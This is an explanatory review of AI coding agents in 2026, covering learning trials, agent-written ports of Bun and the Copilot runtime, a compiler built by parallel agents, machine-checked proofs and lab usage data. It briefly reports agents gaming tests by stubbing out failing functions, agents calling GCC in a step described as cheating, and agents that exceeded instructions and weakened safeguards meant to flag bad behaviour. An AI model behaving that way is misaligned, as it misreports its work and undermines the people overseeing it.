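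The researchers struggled to keep the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% did in the next, despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The quiz came straight after a 35-minute session, so it is weak evidence of what someone will know in a year. The assistant was also an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people think while writing questions and agents need fewer of them, but they did not test this.

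*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students again after a longer delay of 48 hours. Of those who had used AI, 41% could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. This is not very surprising, since the AI had written some of those lines, and a programmer can understand a program without remembering its exact words. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one task.

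Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites trials with a total of 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but left people doing worse afterwards without it. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In another trial, with 211 people, access to AI raised scores on a later test without AI, and those who asked it to explain concepts gained most. This fits what Shen and Tamkin saw, but people in all these trials chose how to use the AI. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for either explanations or answers.

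## Large programs built or rewritten by agents

The trials mostly timed jobs of up to two hours. During 2026, several engineers gave agents jobs that would once have taken a team months or years, and described the results. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar move for the software behind GitHub's coding agent. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a program written from scratch. *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* (sysdesign-wiki) summarises a smaller case, in which one engineer made vinext, a new version of the web framework Next.js.

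| Project | Who or what set the goal | Automatic check | People's part | Time and AI bill | Known faults or doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Sumner, who created it | Bun's existing tests | One engineer watched the agents and adjusted their instructions | 11 days, about $165,000 | 19 new faults, since fixed |
| Copilot runtime | GitHub | Automated tests | One engineer drove the work, teammates reviewed it | 14.5 weeks, about $120,000 | No human read all the code |
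| C compiler | Carlini | Compiler test suites, and an established compiler as a reference | One researcher kept improving the tests | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | Slow output, missing parts, repairs that broke other features |
| vinext | Next.js as it already existed | More than 2,000 tests | One engineer, over 800 agent sessions | About a week, about $1,100 | Covered 94% of what Next.js offers |

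In the three larger projects, the AI cost 15 to 21 cents per line of finished code. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, but no company could hire programmers at that rate.

### The Bun port

Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. It was written in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release it too early or twice, the program may crash. Sumner was tired of fixing such mistakes one at a time. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought rewriting them by hand would halt all other work on Bun for a year.

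He decided to translate the code file by file, keep its structure, and leave improvements for later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were at work.

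When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a folder began to interfere with one another's unfinished work, so he banned the commands responsible. When he later asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, a simple case of gaming the tests. Agents also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

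Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On one operating system they make about 1.39 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. The Rust port passed the tests on all six platforms on 14 May, 11 days after work on it began, and Sumner says nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

The Rust version still had at least 19 faults that the Zig version didn't. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" checks a condition in every version of a program, but Rust leaves "debug_assert" out of the released version, along with any code inside it. One such check also added a file to a list, so the development version worked but the released version never added the file.

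The pattern-based account predicts mistakes like this, which resemble those in the experiments where Python functions were swapped and models kept treating them as if they had their usual meanings. But people who translate between languages also fall for false friends, and the AI reviewers caught subtler errors. In one, the new code asked another library to close a connection and then immediately released the connection's memory. The library would still have been using that memory, and would later have released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. To find the fault, the reviewer had to work out the order of events.

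On the whole, the new Bun seems better than the old one. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes. When he built the same small project 2,000 times in a row, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic was already shipping the port to its users.

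The best-known critic is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) recalls describing Sumner as someone with "beginner energy", who took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve and learned a great deal from mediocre results. If Bun's early code fits that description, some of the improvement may have come from thoroughly re-examining it, which the team could also have done in Zig. Sumner doesn't blame Zig either, but he says the team had tried to fix the memory leaks in Zig and had not trusted the result enough to use it. Rust's protection is also incomplete, because about 4% of the new code is in blocks that allow operations the compiler cannot check.

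Companies that copy the port face a different risk if they need an agent to maintain their code, because they could lose access to it. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when Gergely first asked Sumner about the project, Sumner was reluctant to say much because US export controls had made Claude Fable unavailable.

### The GitHub port

Sumner replaced everything at once, but GitHub changed its Copilot runtime, the loop that runs its agents and their tools, while people were using it. GitHub wanted to build the runtime directly into programs written in six languages, but the old version depended on a separate system, Node.js. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team ported one component at a time and published 135 releases. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull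 requests. Porting one component at a time is slower than Sumner's method, but if a new component fails, the team has a good idea where to look.

GitHub advertised the port of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) writes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub drove the project, but teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages. Toub estimated that he spent about three weeks on the port and that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

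Jovanović also stresses that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,600 hours to read them once, or 40 working weeks, almost three times as long as the port took. Insisting on a full human reading would lose a company most of the time it had saved, so GitHub's confidence must come largely from tests and from reviews of selected parts. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one, or 6 to 21 times when it runs inside another program. Users still had to switch on that faster mode themselves.

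### A compiler from scratch

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel. He specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access. With nobody coordinating them, each agent worked in an endless loop, choosing its own next task and claiming it by writing a small file so that no other agent would start on it.

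Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He found that they had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic tests for every change.

The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it didn't, the program recompiled some of that share with GCC and tried again. Such a search can find one miscompiled file among 1,000 in about ten rounds by halving the number of candidates each time. The agents could then fix different bugs in different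 files.

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It builds Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini also lists serious faults. Its compiled programs run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are all switched off. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, were still buggy. It can build many projects but not all. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version was over 60. The agents got round this by calling GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating.

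Carlini tried hard to remove these faults but mostly failed, because repairs kept breaking things that worked. The check was exact and the agents still couldn't satisfy it, so the model most likely lacked the ability. In Naur's example of a compiler, later programmers' additions ruined the design over about ten years. Carlini's agents had similar trouble after two weeks. But Opus 4.6 is now several versions old, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could not build a compiler that handled any large project.

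Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison quotes him calling it "a competent textbook implementation", of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build. Even without internet access, the model could have drawn on what it had memorized from textbooks and public code, which explain compilers in great detail. A company's unusual internal program would be a harder test. Haim Ari, an engineer at the advertising company Start.io, describes a case closer to that, in which Claude rewrote an in-house Java system for bidding on ads and kept working until the new version matched the old one. Ari gave it explicit completion criteria, and says that without any one of his preparatory steps the work would have collapsed "into endless manual intervention".

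### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A test can show that a program works on the inputs someone tried. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so nobody can try them all. A mathematical proof can cover them all, but such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to write them for existing open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 libraries, as well as bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

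The claims that Claude proved are narrow. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests libraries by feeding random data to small programs that each call some part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs are about 239 of these starting points, or about two per library. Each one establishes a statement of this form:

For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally when it runs in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. It does not crash, misuse memory or fail any of its built-in checks.

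A library for reading photographs could satisfy this statement and return a blank picture every time, because the statement doesn't specify the correct output. It also doesn't cover parts of the library that the test program never calls, and it assumes that the model of the processor and operating system matches the real ones. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes as notably harder to model than RISC-V. In October, Leip's team published a proof covering one complete x86 program, which it produced using leading language models under expert guidance.

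Within those limits the guarantee is strong. It applies to the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler can't undermine it. The usual comparison with the seL4 operating system kernel, whose verification took 20 person-years, overstates Claude's achievement. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it never crashes.

Proofs suit LLMs well because a small, trustworthy checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gave this reason before most of this work began. But the checker cannot judge whether anyone proved the right thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this point about Boris Cherny, who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of Anthropic's programs into formal mathematics and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but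 say that such an exercise doesn't establish that the program is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. Brooks said much the same about the essential difficulty of software. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if experts remain necessary, but the blank photographs show that their argument is sound.

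### What the checks did, and what they left to people

In all of these projects, the agents could check their work against something outside the model. Bun had its old tests, Carlini had GCC, and Anthropic had a proof checker. The engineer who made vinext named a well-specified target as one of four conditions, and warned that the method would work much less well if any one were missing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, generalises this into a rule that people can get only as much out of AI as they can verify, but is wary of the word "verified", since formally verified systems can still have bugs.

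Agents can fail at a large project even when their work can be checked perfectly. In 2026 Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, reports that the proof took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Several earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia that maps which statements depend on which, so that agents can choose what to prove next. The failed attempts supplied only about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. A checker can reject a bad step, but it doesn't divide the work among a few dozen agents. In each of the successful projects, people had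 designed how the work would be divided.

Detailed accounts of large programs that agents built with nothing to check them against are harder to find. Engineer's Codex argues, much as Brooks does, that such projects would be difficult because people find out what a new product should do by trial and error. The nearest documented case, which is only indirect evidence about software, is the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents. The agents failed at the part that an automatic check doesn't cover.

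The checks also explain why one engineer could supervise so much work, since Sumner didn't have to find 972 failing test files or judge each repair himself. He decided that Bun should move to Rust, that the translation should be literal, and that an empty function didn't count as a fix. Those decisions took little time but a lot of knowledge. All three of the larger projects had unusually good people in charge. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, and Toub is a Distinguished Engineer at Microsoft, so the reports don't show what an average programmer would achieve with the same agents.

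### How far to trust the reports

As with the mathematical results, people mostly publish their successes. If 50 companies tried to port a large program this year and 45 gave up, the public record might look the same. Most of the people reporting these projects also have a commercial interest in them. GitHub sells Copilot, which did the porting. Carlini works for Anthropic, and so does Sumner, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. But Carlini and Sumner describe failures in detail, and outsiders can inspect much of what they made. Prisma, a database company, reports that the new Bun kept working under conditions that had broken the old one.

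The figures for time saved are less reliable than the figures for time spent. Sumner's estimate that the port would have taken three engineers about a year is a guess about work that nobody did, and so is Toub's estimate. In METR's 2025 trial, developers misjudged the effect of AI even on tasks they had just finished. Sumner adds that his team would never have spent that year on the port, so the realistic alternative was to keep the old code and go on fixing its bugs. On that view, the agents saved no labour but made the port worthwhile when it had not been before.

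The reported costs are also incomplete. Sumner's $165,000 figure covers AI use, at list price, before the port became the main version of Bun. It doesn't include his own time, the 11 rounds of security review that followed, or the work of fixing the regressions.

Nobody knows yet how easy these programs will be to maintain over time. Bun's engineers can probably still understand their code, because the Rust follows the Zig so closely that, as Sumner says, anyone who understood one will understand the other. In Naur's terms, the port preserved the theory of the program they already had. No person ever had such a theory of Carlini's compiler. To find out how much that matters, two teams would have to port the same program, one by hand and the other with agents, and then maintain the results for several years, but few companies would pay to do a year's work twice.

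## Records of how people direct agents at work

The engineers who ported Bun and the Copilot runtime were experts running unusually large projects. Usage logs cover more ordinary work and record how often people correct an agent, what they correct, and how often the agent finishes without help. Companies that sell the agents own most of these logs. They have data nobody else can see, and they benefit from favorable results.

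### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, a model read the sessions, listed the important decisions in each one and attributed them to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

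This is close to the division of labour that both Cherny and Willison describe, although Claude already makes nearly a third of the planning decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per user message. That rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The model also rated how well each user understood the task. An accountant who has never used Python, but can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, counts as an expert. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, and each message from a novice about five. Anthropic called a session a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. On similar tasks, novices met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices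 gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Directing agents seems to be a skill, but the size of its effect is doubtful. One of the signs of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that is going badly can make a skilled user look like a novice.

Understanding the task mattered more than being a software engineer. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. People outside the profession therefore seem able to steer an agent through jobs they choose themselves. The figures don't show that they could do an engineer's job, because a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses and an engineer's change to a payment system each count as one session. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code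 afterwards. It left out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which are a substantial share of the total, so the averages probably overstate how much steering agents get.

### How long agents run before someone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked after a user's message before stopping. Half of these runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 in January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

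The growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more independence than people gave them. That may be right, but a steady rise could also mean that users were finding longer jobs to hand over. The length of a run also doesn't show whether its result was good. The figures are older than the agents that Cherny described in August as running for days or weeks.

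People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of exchanges compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In a session of four exchanges, each equally likely to be interrupted, that would mean at least one interruption in 31% of experienced users' sessions and 19% of beginners'. People who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and step in, which people who approve every step have little reason to do. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

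Anthropic notes that Suproteem Sarkar's 2025 study of Cursor users similarly found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code that agents wrote. These developers may ask for better-defined changes, or be quicker to see that a change is fine.

Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Agents may have made fewer mistakes, or users may have noticed fewer of them. Suppose every intervention corrects a mistake, and an agent makes six mistakes per session. A user who notices 90% of them intervenes 5.4 times. The number falls to 3.3 if the user notices only 55%, or if the user still notices 90% but the agent makes about 3.7 mistakes. Anthropic reports that success on the hardest internal tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the explanation that agents made fewer mistakes. But Claude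 judged success from the transcripts, and it can also miss a mistake that the user missed and count the task as a success.

### The reasons for stopping

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table matches the most common of these to the four possible reasons for steering: missing ability, missing information, accountability and an agent exceeding its instructions. The matching is approximate because one label can cover several situations.

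| What happened | Share | Likely reason for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude offered a choice of approaches | 35% of Claude's stops | Missing information about what the user wants, or a decision that belongs to the user |
| Claude needed diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Missing information |
| Claude asked about a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Missing information |
| Claude needed passwords or access | 12% | Missing information or permission |
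| Claude asked for approval before acting | 11% | Accountability |
| The user supplied technical context or a correction | 32% of interruptions | Missing information or missing ability |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Missing ability, or exceeding instructions |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | None of the four |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or releasing | 7% | Accountability, or preference |
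| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Missing information, because the user had only just decided |

Most of Claude's own stops were for information or permission that a brilliant new contractor would also have needed. But these stops undercount missing ability, one of the four reasons, because an agent that lacks an ability often doesn't know it and carries on. Missing ability is more likely to show up in the interruptions. The largest group of those combines two cases with very different implications for the argument about intelligence: supplying a fact, such as "This service only accepts dates in the old format", and correcting an error the agent could have found, such as "That loop never ends". Labeling these cases separately in the log would make it much easier to tell what better models will change.

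Some users write the missing information down for later tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed the logs of OpenAI's agent Codex and found that 26.6% of users had "skills", which are saved, shareable instructions for a complicated job.

In one example from Anthropic's own staff, an engineer was accountable for a repair but contributed little else to it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked the engineer for a yes or no on putting it into use. OpenAI has also published a number of cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including two in October in which agents weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

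### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks given to them by the company's staff. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

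OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, describes the basic method. An AI classifier examines the record of a session, estimates how long the task would take a person, and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI also counts human interventions and leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. It had updated the method by November, so the figures from the two reports are not directly comparable.

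Leaving out uncertain cases could change the success rate a lot. For example, if a third of outcomes were uncertain and 46% of the rest were successes, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The task lengths are also estimates, because nobody timed a person doing the same work.

Researchers also changed what they asked agents to do. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. If these were the only tasks and both success rates stayed the same, increasing monitoring from a quarter of the tasks to three-quarters would raise overall success from 39% to 66% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't use its figures to separate the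 effect of better models from that of better choices about what to delegate.

The mix of tasks can also lower the success rate even if the agents have improved, because people hand over harder work as they gain confidence. In METR's second trial, many developers withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for. OpenAI's records are also missing tasks, the ones researchers never delegate, so the 46% doesn't measure the share of a researcher's job that an agent could do.

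The 25% figure is evidence against the claim that coding is solved, because it comes from programming work at a company with some of the best agents in the world and staff who use them all day. But it counts only success without help. If an engineer steps in after ten minutes because a hint will save an hour, the task isn't counted as a success, even though the agent might have completed it alone. That is one reason the rates look so low beside METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours. Another is that METR uses tidier tasks.

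OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes far fewer words to write than a program.

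The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in coming up with ideas.

Steering one agent also takes less of a person's time than it used to. By October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the day's peak. Running several agents at once is much less common among the company's outside customers. Johnston and colleagues found that just over 10% of Codex users ran three or more at once at some point in a week. Running time measures activity, including hours when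 an agent makes no progress.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly measure themselves. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR received free use of the models but no payment.

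One analysis concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

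METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the other causes would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. But there was no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate.

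The estimate is lower than staff's own. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that their output with a new model was about four times what it would otherwise be, according to the news site gentic.news. Both figures could be right, since a fourfold speed-up on two-thirds of the work would only double the overall pace. But in May METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

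The company's public statements, by contrast, were cautious. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. Readers of the public version would not have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

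None of this directly measures how much people steer agents, since people could double their pace while correcting agents all day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, is more useful for that. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

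By August Claude was leading 26% of the work Anthropic measured, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous. Claude rated its own maker's use of Claude, so the ratings may be biased, but bias would not obviously explain the finding that no work was fully autonomous.

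Supervising agents can take very little human attention. In August an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions at Anthropic and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. Much of the remaining human work is reviewing code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

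Staff also still make the judgement calls, though that may change. gentic.news reports an Anthropic comparison in which the best model's choice of next step was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison covered steps within a project, which are smaller choices than which project to start.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Public code projects provide a check on the companies' figures, because the maintainers who accept or reject changes don't sell agents and anyone can look up their decisions. In 2025 Miku Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the requests, and 54.9% of those went in without changes, so about 46% of all the requests were accepted as submitted. The other accepted requests needed revisions, notably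 to fix bugs, improve documentation or follow the project's own standards. A developer had usually chosen the task and could discard bad attempts before anyone else saw them, so the acceptance rate reflects the developer's judgment as well as the agent's work.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, a 2026 study by Ramtin Ehsani and colleagues, covers about 33,000 pull requests from five agents. Maintainers accepted changes to documentation and build settings most often, and bug fixes and attempts to make programs faster least often. The requests they didn't accept tended to be larger, touch more files and fail the project's automatic tests, all of which could reflect the agents' lack of ability.

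Ehsani and colleagues read 600 of the requests and also found duplicates of existing work, features nobody wanted, and requests that no reviewer had seriously looked at. The code in a duplicate or an unwanted feature may be perfect, but the agent, or the person who sent it, didn't know what the project needed. An unreviewed request is evidence only that maintainers are short of time, and a better model will worsen that shortage if it sends them more requests.

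Developers also accept or reject an agent's code before they know how it will affect later work. Sarkar found that organisations merged about 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default, with no significant rise in the share they later reversed. Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't, and found that the gain in speed faded while the code stayed more complex and produced more warnings from automatic analysis. These results are compatible because a team reverses a change when something visibly breaks, but code that is merely harder to follow stays in place and slows down whoever has to change it next. Both studies used agents from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents may write simpler code, or may handle complicated code so well that it burdens only human maintainers.

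## Forecasts, surveys and employment figures

Some predictions about how AI would change programming can now be checked because their dates have passed. If agents were taking over the work, surveys of programmers and employment figures should also show it by now, although both are harder to interpret than they seem.

### The 90% forecast

Dario Amodei made the best-known prediction on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where" AI wrote essentially all of it. People who quote him often leave out the "may". They also leave out his next point, that programmers would still have to specify what the app should do, make the overall design decisions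 and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while they still had such work to do, but said that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems". Fortune (2025) reported that week that the shift he predicted could eliminate thousands of jobs.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably assumes that he meant Anthropic's own, and estimates that seven months after the speech, AI was writing about 50% of the lines Anthropic's staff merged, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The estimate relies partly on private conversations with employees. Shortly before this estimate, Amodei told the software executive Marc Benioff that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams".

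So the forecast missed its date even on the most generous interpretation. The share has kept rising, and The Next Web has since reported 80% for Anthropic. In April 2026, 13 months after the forecast, Snap's chief executive put AI's share of the company's new code at 65%, well short of "essentially all".

A sceptical forecast from the same week was less accurate. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said that AI would write more like 20% to 30% of code, not 90%. He gave no deadline, and the figure may still be right for some companies, but AI writes a much larger share of the code at Anthropic and Snap.

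Neither number measures how many engineers a company needs. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If an agent now writes 90 of them, AI's share of the code is 90%. If the programmer still writes all 100 and the agent adds 900 lines of charts and one-off scripts that nobody would have bothered with before, the share is also 90%, but the programmer has just as much work. Even in the first case, the SAP developers, who wrote code for 29% of their week, would save only about 26% of their time, minus the time they took to check the agent's work.

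Redwood Research guesses that having AI write 90% of the code would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. A reader replied that good companies don't merge worthless code, and that anything under a fourfold increase in productivity would be surprising. Amodei has complained that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers", which would indeed be the wrong test.

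### Forecasts that were too slow

Other predictions extended a trend. CBMM's 2025 talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* projected forward METR's finding that time horizons double about every seven months. It predicted that a model would be able to do a full day's intellectual work with 50% probability in early 2027. Models reached that point about a year earlier than predicted. Claude Opus 4.6, in use by March 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the seven-month trend would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours that month.

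Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that models had improved over the previous three years roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted how far ahead coding would be. His largest forecast from March 2025 isn't due yet. He was 70% or 80% confident that within two to four years, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer.

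### Patel and Erdil

In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel was sceptical that the models showed true intelligence and gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The speed of the mathematical results did much to change Patel's mind, though he did not conclude that the models think as mathematicians do. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. The ability matters a great deal in mathematics, where the aim is to understand, but he argues that AI companies mostly want any recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether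 or not anyone understands why it works. A persistent system could find many such recipes by combining known ideas. One of his examples is the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. A friend of his at an AI company thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

This reasoning could be right even if the pattern-based account is largely true. Its weak point is that it compares a proof, which a computer can check easily, to a training method, which takes expensive experiments with noisy results to test. When Epoch AI gave two models a task of this kind, the better one achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but both models are older than the current ones.

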